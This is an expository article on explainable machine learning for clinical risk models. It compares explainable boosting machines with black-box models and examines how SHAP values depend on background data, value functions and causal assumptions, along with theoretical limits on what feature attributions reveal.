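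Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the result in practice. They trained a GAM without pairwise terms in InterpretML on census data about commuting and explained it with the shap package's Kernel SHAP at its default settings. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. The match depends on explaining the log-odds, because the same model has interactions between features when its output is expressed as a probability.

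When a model includes pair terms, SHAP splits each pair's joint effect equally between the two features. If the invented pair term averages zero over the background data at every fixed age and every fixed blood pressure, the man's SHAP values are +0.8 for age and +0.4 for blood pressure. The EBM's explanation lists the pair's +0.2 on a separate line. SHAP interaction values also show pairs separately, but they may differ from the terms on InterpretML's chart, because the same model can be written as curves and pairs in more than one way.

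With either method, a list of terms for one patient may not show how the prediction would change if the patient's details changed slightly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that even without interactions, SHAP values can be uninformative about a complicated function because they can be unstable. If the age curve jumps at 75, an age term of +0.7 for a man of 74 is a poor guide to his risk next year. An EBM's user can see the jump by looking at the rest of the curve, which someone given only a SHAP list doesn't have.

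### Are EBMs as accurate as black boxes?

According to InterpretML, EBMs are "often as accurate as state-of-the-art blackbox models". Nori and colleagues supported this claim in 2019 with AUROC scores on five datasets. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On heart disease, the EBM scored 0.916 and a random forest scored 0.89. On credit fraud, XGBoost scored slightly higher than the EBM, at 0.981 compared with 0.975.

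This evidence is thin because the heart data cover 303 patients and every model ran with its default settings. LightGBM, another package for boosted trees, scored 0.685 on the fraud data, while logistic regression scored 0.979. LightGBM's low score seems to come from an unsuitable default rather than a limit of boosted trees.

A much larger clinical test supports the claim better. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models on a test set of 88,413 survey respondents. The EBM scored 0.8430, XGBoost 0.8430, CatBoost (a third boosted-tree package) 0.8439 and TabICL 0.8440. TabICL is a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network pretrained on many other tables that takes the new dataset's labelled cases as input instead of training on them. No competitor beat the EBM by more than 0.005, the margin set in advance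 as too small to matter. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for the whole test set, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The additive form sometimes reduces accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model made of splines (smooth curves joined from short pieces) reached 0.900. The paper argues against the glassbox approach. It builds a new predictor from the black box's explanations and measures how much accuracy is lost. The loss was small, so on these datasets a hospital could keep the more accurate model and still learn most of what the additive one would have shown. But the additive model was not an EBM, and a predictor's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that any single patient's explanation is right.

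*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a spline model that adds up curves for single features and surfaces for pairs of features. Across 300 datasets and without tuning, it came 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. But the model includes every possible pair, so with 20 features a reader would face 190 surfaces instead of the EBM's 18. The paper also summarises a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 datasets, in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five black boxes.

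Meanwhile, black-box models have improved. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess, based on how often they beat each other across datasets. A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time, according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), which uses the EBM as one of its baselines on the same benchmark. RealMLP, a neural network, led TabArena's 2025 table with 1,569 points, and no EBM was among the 14 highest-rated entries. A year later, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,676 points for its own foundation model, which placed only 11th of 99.

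These rankings are compatible with the cardiovascular result because Elo counts wins and ignores their size. TabICL's lead of 0.001 over the EBM would count as a win, though it would hardly change patients' care. An EBM will probably lose to the best current black boxes on most datasets, often by very little and sometimes by enough to matter. A hospital can measure the gap by training an EBM and a black box on its own records.

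Bordt and von Luxburg partly explain why the gap is often small. They measured how heavily different models relied on interactions on four datasets. Some interaction seemed necessary for the best accuracy on the harder datasets, but several models used far more than that. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, relied heavily on interactions but still tended to be less accurate than a GAM with none.

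Hospitals also need models that cope with patients unlike those in the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed connected regions of cases from the training data, then tested their spline-based additive model and LightGBM on those regions. The additive model lost less accuracy on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.25 in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. Two datasets account for more than 60% of that advantage, and the average over the other 20 is about 0.10. Dimitriadis and colleagues credit the smoothness of splines, so the advantage may not carry over to EBMs, whose curves change in steps.

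### Where reading the curves goes wrong

An EBM's explanation is always true to the model. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) give several reasons to doubt that the curves also describe the patients accurately.

Correlated features cause the most common problem. Suppose a hospital records two measures of blood pressure that rise and fall together. A model that adds 0.6 for the first and nothing for the second makes nearly the same predictions as one that does the reverse, or one that adds 0.3 for each, so we can't tell from the data which is right. An EBM trained on each feature in rotation tends to split the effect between the two. This is reasonable, but a kidney test worth 0.4 would then rank above both measures, even though blood pressure adds 0.6 in total.

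Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data in which the outcome depended on features 1, 5 and 6. Feature 3 was not in the formula for the outcome, but feature 5 was almost exactly its square. They trained neural additive models, which learn each curve with a small neural network. The average error was 0.528 with features 1, 5 and 6 and 0.539 with features 1, 3 and 6, while repeated runs of the same model varied by about 0.01. The second model shows a clear effect for feature 3, which has no direct effect, and this mistake is almost impossible to detect from the model's accuracy. An EBM would have the same problem, because the ambiguity is in the data. Its error bars don't help much, because all 16 copies use the same procedure to divide the effect between related features.

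Single curves and pair terms can also trade places. In the worked example, the man gets +0.7 for age and +0.2 for the pair. Lowering the age curve by 0.2 at 74 and raising the pair term by 0.2 for all 74-year-olds leaves every prediction unchanged, but age now shows +0.5 and the pair +0.4. InterpretML includes a tool called purify for this, which moves into the single curves whatever part of a pair term depends on one feature alone. That settles how to write the model down, though a reader can still go wrong by looking only at the curves. Zhang and colleagues give the example

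$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)-0.1x_1-0.1x_2$$

In this form, both single-feature terms slope downwards. But raising whichever feature has the lower value increases the output by 0.9 per unit, because the pair term rises faster than the single-feature term falls.

The training algorithm also shapes the curves. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2021 comparison by Chang and colleagues found spline models too smooth to follow sharp jumps in the data, which tree-based additive models captured. Suppose the true risk drops abruptly at the blood pressure at which doctors start treatment. An EBM could show the drop, and a doctor might guess the cause, while a spline model fitted to the same patients would smooth it into a gentle slope. But Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some spline curves and surfaces had steep features in regions with no cases.

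When curves can differ this much at similar accuracy, Zhang and colleagues recommend showing domain experts several good models instead of one. They consider a single model sufficient for a hospital that only wants consistent predictions, but risky for researchers who want to learn about a disease from the curves.

An EBM can also be too long to read. Caruana mentions a pneumonia dataset with 46 features. With the default number of pairs, an EBM for it would have 46 curves and about 41 surfaces, and a doctor is unlikely to study nearly 90 charts. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that additive models are usually interpretable when their curves are few and smooth, but that even simple models are hard to interpret when they have more than two possible outcomes. Developers can delete the weakest terms and check how much accuracy the model loses. Even a short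 model needs careful reading, since data scientists have misread InterpretML's charts in user studies.

Finally, a curve shows an association, not a cause. A well-known additive model in medicine predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, but this doesn't mean that asthma protects the lungs. An EBM makes such a pattern easy to find, but a reader needs medical knowledge to recognise that it is misleading.

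### Explaining other people's models

Caruana recommends post-hoc methods for people who can't train the model themselves, for instance because a vendor supplied it, or who must use a particular kind of black box. He thinks everyone else should use a glassbox model. He helped develop the EBM, so he is not neutral, but a hospital that buys its predictions can only use post-hoc methods.

For these cases, an analyst can run InterpretML's four post-hoc methods on the same model in a few lines of code. This makes it easy to notice when two methods give conflicting explanations, but each method still has its own limits.

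InterpretML's own example, *Explain Blackbox Classifiers*, has a weakness in how it uses SHAP to explain a model of people's incomes. It gives SHAP a single background case, made of the median of every column, so the attributions measure how far each prediction is from the prediction for that case, not from the average prediction. The data have a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation, and no occupation covers more than half of the people, so the median is "no" in all of these columns. SHAP therefore compares each person with someone who has no occupation, not even "unknown".

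## How absent and correlated features change a SHAP value

A model can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in absent features with values from other patients. The analyst has to decide which patients to take the values from, and whether those patients must resemble the one whose prediction is being explained. Both decisions are part of the value function, so they can change the SHAP values even if the model stays the same.

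### Changing the background data

The intensive-care model from earlier predicts a risk of 10 + 20a + 10b + 20ab percent, and the patient is over 65 with low blood oxygen. So far, half the background patients had low oxygen and half were over 65.

Now suppose the background data come from a geriatric ward where everyone is over 65 and half have low oxygen. The average prediction is 40%. Revealing the patient's age doesn't change the expected risk, because every background patient is over 65 too. Revealing her oxygen raises it from 40% to 60%, whichever feature is revealed first. If everyone in the background is 65 or under, age becomes the more important feature.

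| Background patients | Average prediction | Low oxygen | Age over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half over 65 | 30% | +17.5 | +12.5 |
| All over 65 | 40% | +20 | 0 |
| All 65 or under | 20% | +15 | +25 |

All three rows are correct, but they compare her with different people. Age doesn't explain why her risk is higher than that of other patients on the geriatric ward. A doctor who sees a SHAP value of 0 for age without knowing the comparison group could conclude that the model ignores age, even though its prediction would fall from 60% to 30% if she were younger.

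This freedom can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss a method that compares each case with a single reference case. A bank could compare a rejected loan applicant with a reference applicant of the same age. Age would then get an attribution of zero, and the explanation would list only things that the applicant can change. But somebody has to choose the reference case, and readers have to keep it in mind. When no choice is compelling, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many randomly drawn reference cases.

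Analysts can also change the comparison unintentionally through their choice of background cases. SHAP's tutorials often use 100 of these cases, according to Hwang and colleagues. Instead of sampling cases, some analysts summarise the data with k-means, which replaces groups of similar cases with their averages. Hwang and colleagues point out that this defines a different value function, so the results no longer estimate the SHAP values that the full training data would give.

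Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, object to using the whole population as background. If a hospital's model changes only in how it scores children, an adult's SHAP values can change too, because SHAP fills in children's ages when it treats the adult's age as unknown. Their alternative varies the features slightly around the patient's own values and measures how much knowing each feature reduces the variation in the output. This keeps dissimilar patients out of the explanation. But in a linear model, a feature's score depends on the square of its weight, so a doctor can't tell from the score whether the feature raised or lowered the risk.

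### Two rules for filling in a feature

Even with fixed background data, there are two common ways to fill in the unknown features. Let $x_S$ be the patient's values for the known features $S$, and let $X_{\bar S}$ be the values that SHAP fills in for the rest. The *interventional* value function is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and the *observational* value function is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

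The interventional function takes the unknown values from any background patient. The observational function takes them only from patients who match the known values, as the condition after the vertical bar indicates. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls these the two most natural and common choices.

Features in biomedical data are rarely independent, so the two functions usually disagree. An extreme case shows how. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10 + 40a percent, where a is again low oxygen. The records also contain a feature b that is an exact copy of a, perhaps because two departments enter the same reading, and the model ignores it. Half the background patients have low oxygen. For a patient with low oxygen, the expected outputs are:

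| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| a only | 50% | 50% |
| b only | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

The two rules differ only in the third row, where b is known and a is absent. The interventional rule fills in a from any background patient, so knowing b doesn't change the average prediction. The observational rule uses only patients with the same b, all of whom have low oxygen. Interventional SHAP therefore gives 20 points to a and 0 to b, while observational SHAP gives 10 to each.

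### Should a feature that the model ignores get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to argue that it should not. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so to find out what an input does, we have to set it to some value and leave the others alone. In a hospital, this would mean taking a random patient's form, changing the oxygen field to "low" and running the model again. The other fields remain correlated with each other, but not with the oxygen field. They show that the model's average output over patients changed in this way is the interventional value function.

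Sundararajan and Najmi found that observational SHAP also credits unused features in real data. They trained a linear model to predict how far diabetes had progressed in 442 patients after a year. Of the ten features, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Observational SHAP still gave nonzero values to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness check, this could lead people to believe a model is sensitive to a feature it doesn't use.

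Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider it an advantage that observational SHAP can credit features a model doesn't use but that are correlated with ones it does. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Interventional SHAP gave sex a value of zero in the new network, whereas observational SHAP explained both networks similarly. The new network had probably learned to get the same information from features correlated with sex.

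These results are compatible. A nonzero value for an unused field would mislead a hospital checking whether its software reads that field. But a regulator checking whether a lender's predictions follow race through applicants' postcodes would miss the connection if race got a value of zero. Still, a nonzero observational value doesn't prove that the model uses a proxy improperly. In the example above, b gets 10 points only because it is correlated with a good reason for the prediction.

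Experiments haven't settled the question, because each side measures accuracy by its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. Interventional SHAP came closer to this in simulated data and in data from smartphone motion sensors, as it had to, because for a linear model the interventional value is exactly this quantity. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, report the opposite result. They extended Kernel SHAP to account for correlations and found that their version came closer to the true Shapley values, which they define with the observational function.

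### Patients who cannot exist

The interventional rule can produce impossible patients. To calculate what a newborn's age contributes when his weight is unknown, SHAP combines his age of two days with the weight of a random background patient, perhaps 82 kg. The training data contained no such baby, so a linear model extrapolates, and a decision tree puts him into whatever group its tests lead to. The resulting prediction means little, but SHAP includes it in the average from which it calculates the real baby's values.

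Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a common way SHAP ends up combining feature values that don't fit together. Analysts often calculate one feature from others. Body mass index, for example, is weight divided by height squared. If SHAP keeps a patient's weight and height but fills in someone else's body mass index, the three numbers almost certainly won't match.

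In the copied-feature example, suppose the model is 10 + 40a + 40a(1 − b) instead of 10 + 40a. For every real patient a equals b, so the extra term is zero and the two models agree. But interventional SHAP also runs the new model on a patient with a = 1 and b = 0, for whom it predicts 90%, so a gets 30 points and b gets −10. A doctor would think b lowers the patient's risk, but the −10 comes entirely from a patient who cannot exist. Observational SHAP gives 10 and 10 for both models because it only runs them on possible patients.

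Frye and colleagues measured how often such mixtures spoil an explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In normal cases, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In outliers, which made up 1% of the cases, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. They trained a model that identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Interventional SHAP did not rank them highest for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. This is because mixing two normal cases often creates an outlier, so inputs that are rare in the data are common among the mixtures SHAP uses.

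Observational SHAP made far fewer mistakes, but it had an advantage in this test. Frye and colleagues had generated the data, so they could fill in absent features from the exact distribution, which a hospital doesn't know for its patients.

### The cost of using only realistic patients

The observational rule requires the likely values of a patient's unknown features given any group of known ones. Aas and colleagues note that analysts seldom know these. Sundararajan and Najmi show why the simplest approach, looking for matching patients in the training data, fails. If age, weight and test results are all recorded precisely, a patient may share none of these values with anyone else in the data. Then the first feature SHAP reveals matches only her, so it gets the entire difference between her prediction and the average. Each feature comes first equally often, so averaging over all orders gives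 every feature the same SHAP value, whatever the model does.

Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting patients as matches if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The two thresholds gave different attributions, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose a threshold. Aas and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of the features, and provide an R package, shapr, for doing so. Frye and colleagues also estimate this distribution, and one of their methods trains a separate neural network to generate plausible values. With either approach, the explanation depends on a second model, so a doctor who sees an odd attribution can't tell which model caused it.

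Kumar and colleagues point out another problem, which remains even if the distribution is known perfectly. In the intensive-care example with mixed background data, oxygen had 17.5 points and age had 12.5. If the records contain an exact copy of the oxygen feature, observational SHAP treats it as a third player. Oxygen and its copy then get 8.3 points each, and age gets 13.3. Age becomes the top feature, although the predictions are the same and the copy adds no information. Two auditors could therefore get different results for the same model, depending on whether they include a redundant feature.

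One remedy is to present correlated features as a group, and Aas and colleagues propose a method for this. Grouping makes the list easier to read, but adding up the values afterwards doesn't fully undo the effect of the copy, since the two oxygen values sum to 16.7, not 17.5.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22 and advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP's developers Lundberg and Lee, argue that the better rule depends on the application. The interventional rule is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how a program responds to its inputs, as long as the program behaves sensibly for unusual combinations of them. The observational rule suits a researcher who wants to know which features carry information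 about the outcome.

An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports this second use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 groups of these features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the first forest's observational SHAP values, averaged over people. With only ten yes-or-no features, they could estimate the likely values of absent features directly from the data. This is much harder with 40 continuous measurements.

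Chen and colleagues' position seems the most useful in practice, but it requires analysts to decide what they want to know before they choose a rule. It also does not solve the problems that Kumar and colleagues describe.

### Why neither rule measures the effect of a treatment

The word "interventional" can mislead clinicians, who use "intervention" for something done to a patient. In interventional SHAP, the intervention is a change to the model's input. Janzing and colleagues stress that they are not describing causes in the world outside the computer.

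Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death as 15 + 40s − 10t percent, where s is 1 if the patient is severely ill, t is 1 if the patient receives intensive treatment, and each is 0 otherwise. Half the background patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severely ill patients intensively and 20% of the others. The average prediction for the background patients is 30%, and the prediction for a severely ill patient who receives intensive treatment is 45%.

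Interventional SHAP gives +20 to severity and −5 to treatment. Treatment lowers the model's prediction by 10 points, but its value is −5 because half the background patients are also treated. Observational SHAP gives +12.5 to severity and +2.5 to treatment, so the treatment appears to raise her risk. Conditioning only on her treatment raises the expected risk from 30% to 37%, because most treated patients are severely ill. Sundararajan and Najmi give a similar example in which observational SHAP assigns a negative value to a feature that always increases the output.

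The interventional −5 has the right sign for this model, but the model may be wrong about the treatment. If doctors tend to treat the sickest of the severely ill and the records don't show who they are, treated patients will die more often than their records would suggest. A model trained on these records will underestimate the benefit of treatment, or may even associate treatment with a higher risk, and its SHAP values will reflect that error.

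Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the calculation. Kumar and colleagues describe *asymmetric Shapley values*, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If severity influences treatment and not the other way round, the calculation always reveals severity first. If one feature is an exact copy caused by another, the copy gets a value of zero and the other features' values don't change, which solves the problem with the oxygen readings.

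The name comes from the symmetry property, which this approach gives up. Lundberg and Lee claimed that their three conditions made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that it matters more to SHAP's justification than that. A method that always reveals the features in one fixed order also meets the three conditions, so they aren't enough to single out the Shapley values.

Another approach changes the value function. *Causal Shapley values*, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020 and which *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) cites, use

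$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* means that the known features are set in the patient rather than on the form, so that their consequences follow. Making a patient severely ill would give her an 80% chance of treatment. Treating her would not change how ill she was when she arrived. If severity is a cause of treatment and nothing else influences both, the different methods give the following values:

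| Method | Severe illness | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | +20 | −5 |
| Observational SHAP | +12.5 | +2.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | +17 | −2 |
| Causal Shapley values | +18.5 | −3.5 |

The last two rows depend on knowing that severity influences treatment. Somebody has to work out that direction of influence from outside the model, for example from medical knowledge or trials. Causal Shapley values also require assumptions about unrecorded causes. If frailty makes patients both more severely ill and less likely to be treated, the 80% in the calculation no longer describes the effect of severity alone.

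Asymmetric Shapley values can work with incomplete causal knowledge, but the results then depend on how much the analyst knows, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation. Newer work still requires outside knowledge. The subtitle of *cc-Shapley* (2026) states that measuring feature importance "needs causal context".

Even with the right causal knowledge, causal Shapley values divide up the model's prediction, not the patient's actual risk. If the model underestimates a treatment's benefit, they will too.

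### What the shap package calculates

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational function, but their Kernel SHAP approximates those values by filling in absent features as if they were independent of the known ones. As Kumar and colleagues and Janzing and colleagues point out, this means it calculates interventional values instead. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional values are the correct ones and the original definition is wrong. InterpretML's SHAP option uses Kernel SHAP, so its values are also interventional.

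For tree models, the package offers an interventional mode, which uses background data, and a "tree path dependent" mode, which is the branch-weighting calculation described earlier and needs no background data. Version 0.47, from 2025, defaulted to the interventional mode if the user supplied background data and to the path-dependent mode otherwise. An analyst who leaves out the optional background data therefore gets a different kind of SHAP value.

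Researchers disagree about what the path-dependent values represent. Kumar and colleagues classify them as observational, but note that the values give no credit to features the trees don't use. Frye and colleagues found that the values were roughly similar to the interventional ones but gave more credit to the most predictive feature. Aas and colleagues report that the values can be highly inaccurate by the observational definition when features are correlated. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi in an email that the method assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

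This means path-dependent values depend on the order of the tests in the tree. The model of severity and treatment can be written as a tree that tests either feature first, and both trees make the same prediction for every patient. For the severely ill patient who is treated, the path-dependent mode gives treatment a value of −3.5 when the tree tests severity first and +1 when it tests treatment first. The interventional mode gives −5 for both trees. A clinical paper that reports SHAP values from a tree model should therefore state which mode it used and, if interventional, who the background patients were.

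## What has been proved about the limits of SHAP values

Even if an analyst chooses suitable background data and a value function and calculates the SHAP values exactly, a doctor or an auditor may still not learn what they want to know from them. Researchers have proved this in several ways. Each proof starts from a definition of what an explanation should achieve, so how much it matters to a hospital depends on whether the hospital needs explanations to achieve the same thing.

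### One SHAP value for two opposite models

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from age alone. It predicts 50% at age 70 and 45% at age 71, and its average prediction over the background patients is 30%. Because age is the only feature, SHAP attributes the whole difference from the average to it, so a 70-year-old gets a SHAP value of +20 percentage points for age. A reader could easily conclude that the predicted risk rises with age, but it falls by five points between 70 and 71.

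The +20 doesn't distinguish this model from one whose predictions rise. In the table, half of the background patients are 50 years old and half are 71.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at 50 | 15% | 5% |
| Prediction at 70 | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction at 71 | 45% | 55% |
| Average over the background | 30% | 30% |
| SHAP value of age at 70 | +20 | +20 |

Model B predicts a higher risk than model A at age 71 and a lower risk at age 50. These differences cancel out, so the models have the same average prediction. A SHAP value of zero is just as ambiguous. If model B predicted 30% at age 70 instead of 50%, age would have a SHAP value of zero at 70, even though the prediction would jump to 55% at 71.

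In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that all methods that are linear and *complete* (another word for efficient) have this problem. These include interventional SHAP and integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the patient.

The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich. Roughly, a model must be able to behave one way close to the patient and compensate further away, as models A and B do. Neural networks easily meet this condition, and even a small decision tree can meet it.

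Now imagine a doctor who sees only the SHAP values and uses some rule to decide whether the predicted risk would rise or fall with age. The rule can be as clever as she likes, and it may include tossing a coin. Call its lowest chance of being right about any model that rises its sensitivity, and its lowest chance of being right about any model that falls its specificity. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

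A doctor who ignores the SHAP values and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one who always answers "rise" gets 1 + 0 = 1. No rule can guarantee a total above 1.

Models A and B give the doctor the same SHAP value, so her rule treats them identically. If the rule gives the answer "rise" 80% of the time, it is right 80% of the time for model B and 20% for model A. With more features, the same construction works for each feature separately, because interventional SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model one by one. Twenty features allow more than a million combinations of rising and falling curves, all with the same prediction for the patient and the same 20 SHAP values.

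Because of this theorem, the rejected mortgage applicant isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing if he uses his SHAP values to judge whether paying off a debt would help. The theorem also matters to an auditor checking for features that a model should not use. The auditor might see a SHAP value of zero for the code of the clinic that took a scan and conclude that the model ignores the code, even though a different code would change the prediction.

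However, +20 still correctly measures how far age moves this prediction from the average. The theorem also doesn't apply if the reader knows the model is simple enough. For example, if the model is linear and the average background patient is 60, a SHAP value of +20 at age 70 means that the prediction rises by exactly two points per year of age. The doctor can work this out only because she knows the model is linear.

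### Running the model instead

The guarantee fails only in the worst case, so trained models might behave better. A hospital's risk model, for example, probably doesn't zigzag with age as model A does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore also analyzes the average case and reports experiments on eight datasets. In the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing at tasks such as finding a change that would improve the outcome. The results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but eight datasets can't show how often SHAP would mislead the users of a particular clinical model.

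Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For models A and B, the doctor only has to enter age 71. If she wants to know whether any blood pressure between 100 and 140 would bring the predicted risk below 20%, she can try random values in that range. If 5% of them would do so, sixty attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one. SHAP, by comparison, can need thousands of model evaluations per patient.

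Running the model repeatedly also has limits. If the doctor wants to test every combination of ten values for each of five features, she needs 100,000 runs, and some of those combinations will describe patients who can't exist. She also needs access to the model. A patient who has only a printed list of attributions can't run it, so the hospital or the bank would have to answer the question for her.

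### What an explanation reveals about the rest of the model

An auditor usually wants to know more than how a model's prediction for one patient would change if that patient were a year older. Günther and colleagues asked whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model that the prediction alone does not.

The definition starts from the set of models the auditor considers possible, for example all decision trees. When she learns that a patient's predicted risk is 50%, she can rule out every model that predicts something else for that patient. The SHAP values then let her rule out every model that would have produced different values. The explanation is *informative* if the set of models left after she sees the SHAP values is less complex than the set left after she saw only the prediction.

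The measure of complexity is how well the set can fit random demands. Take a sample of n patients and toss a coin for each, demanding a high prediction for heads and a low one for tails. Then pick the model in the set that meets the demands best. Its average success over many samples and tosses is the set's *Rademacher complexity*:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=E\Bigl[\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{s_1 f(x_1)+\dots+s_n f(x_n)}{n}\Bigr]$$

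Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of models, $x_i$ is patient $i$, and $s_i$ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Predictions run from −1 to +1, and "max" is the best fit any model in the set achieves. A set with one model has complexity 0, since the model's successes and failures cancel out over many tosses. If the set contains a matching model for each possible pattern of heads and tails, the complexity is 1.

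Günther and colleagues call an explanation *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one model. Counting excluded models is too weak a test, because a non-trivial explanation may still tell the auditor almost nothing. They also consider an explanation that only repeats the prediction. It is perfectly faithful to the model, depends on the patient, and would meet many of the criteria for good explanations in the literature, but the auditor learns nothing from it.

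A SHAP explanation can be informative when the model is very simple. Suppose the auditor knows that a model uses only age and makes a single cut, so it has two possible predictions. A 70-year-old gets a prediction of 50% and a SHAP value of +20, so the average prediction is 30%. Patients on the other side of the cut must then have a predicted risk below 30%. They must also make up at least 40% of the background patients, since that is the share needed to bring the average down to 30% if their predicted risk is zero. The auditor therefore knows that the model doesn't predict more than 50% for anyone, including patients she has never seen.

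Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP explanations are never informative when the model could be any decision tree, with no limit on depth. This holds for every tree, every patient and every sample size.

The proof works because, apart from the average prediction, SHAP only uses the model's outputs on inputs that keep at least one value from the patient whose prediction the auditor is examining. If the features are continuous measurements, two patients almost never have exactly the same blood pressure or kidney result. A deep tree can therefore put each of the n sampled patients in a tiny leaf of their own, give that leaf whichever prediction the coin flip assigns, and make the leaf exclude every input that shares a value with the examined patient. Because these leaves are so small, the rest of the tree can still bring the average to the required level. The tree then matches every coin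 flip and has the right SHAP values, so knowing those values doesn't reduce the set's complexity.

For a model with 20 features, a SHAP explanation consists of 20 numbers. SHAP calculates them from the model's expected output for each group of known features, which gives 1,048,575 values besides the prediction itself. Many different models can therefore have the same 20 numbers.

The result also holds for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model. The SHAP value for age gives the height of the age curve at 70, relative to its average. It doesn't give the height at 60 or 80, and a curve with unlimited cuts could have any height there.

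### When SHAP is informative

Günther and colleagues also proved that SHAP is informative for large enough samples if the auditor knows that the tree has at most K levels of tests. Such a tree has at most 2^K leaves. If all of them are needed to meet the random demands, there is little room left to adjust the tree's average prediction. The auditor can work out what that average must be from the SHAP values, and can then rule out some of the trees that meet the demands because their average is wrong.

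SHAP is also informative if the auditor knows a grid that divides the patients into cells, such as one for each combination of five-year age band and blood pressure band, and the model is constant within each cell. But this can fail when the patients occupy only part of the grid. In an example from Günther and colleagues, two features are always equal, so all the data lie on the diagonal. Interventional SHAP also runs the model off the diagonal, where there are no patients. Günther and colleagues could produce any SHAP values they needed by changing the model only there, without changing any real predictions. The copied oxygen reading had the same weakness, because its value of −10 came from an imaginary patient.

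These results suggest that a developer could make an explanation more useful by also disclosing a property of the model, such as its maximum depth. Some of the same researchers have since proposed explanation cards for reporting such information. A developer could also guarantee that similar patients get similar explanations. Günther and colleagues proved that this guarantee makes gradient explanations, which report the model's slope at the patient's data, informative for differentiable models with bounded slopes. They don't give a corresponding proof for SHAP, so a hospital can't assume that stable SHAP values are informative too.

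Explanations that cover a whole region can be more informative. An *anchor* is a rule such as "patients over 65 with low oxygen count as high-risk". If the rule holds without exception, it is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the model's decision for everyone it covers. If it holds for only 95% of those patients, it is not informative for such trees, because they can behave in any way on the exceptions.

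### How far the informativeness results reach

The positive result for shallow trees theoretically covers any single tree trained in practice, since its depth is limited, but the proof uses samples of at least 2^K patients for a tree with K levels. For ten levels, this means 1,024 patients. A typical boosted model might contain 1,000 trees with six levels each. Written as a single tree, it could have up to 6,000 levels, and no hospital will ever have 2^6000 patients. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition only separates explanations that carry information from those that don't, without measuring how much they carry.

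The proof of the negative result assumes continuous features, but hospital records also contain many yes-or-no fields. If a dataset has ten features, all yes-or-no, the only possible patient who shares no value with a given patient is the one with every answer reversed. A tree then has almost no room for the tiny leaves that the proof requires. Most clinical datasets fall between the all-continuous and all-yes-or-no cases.

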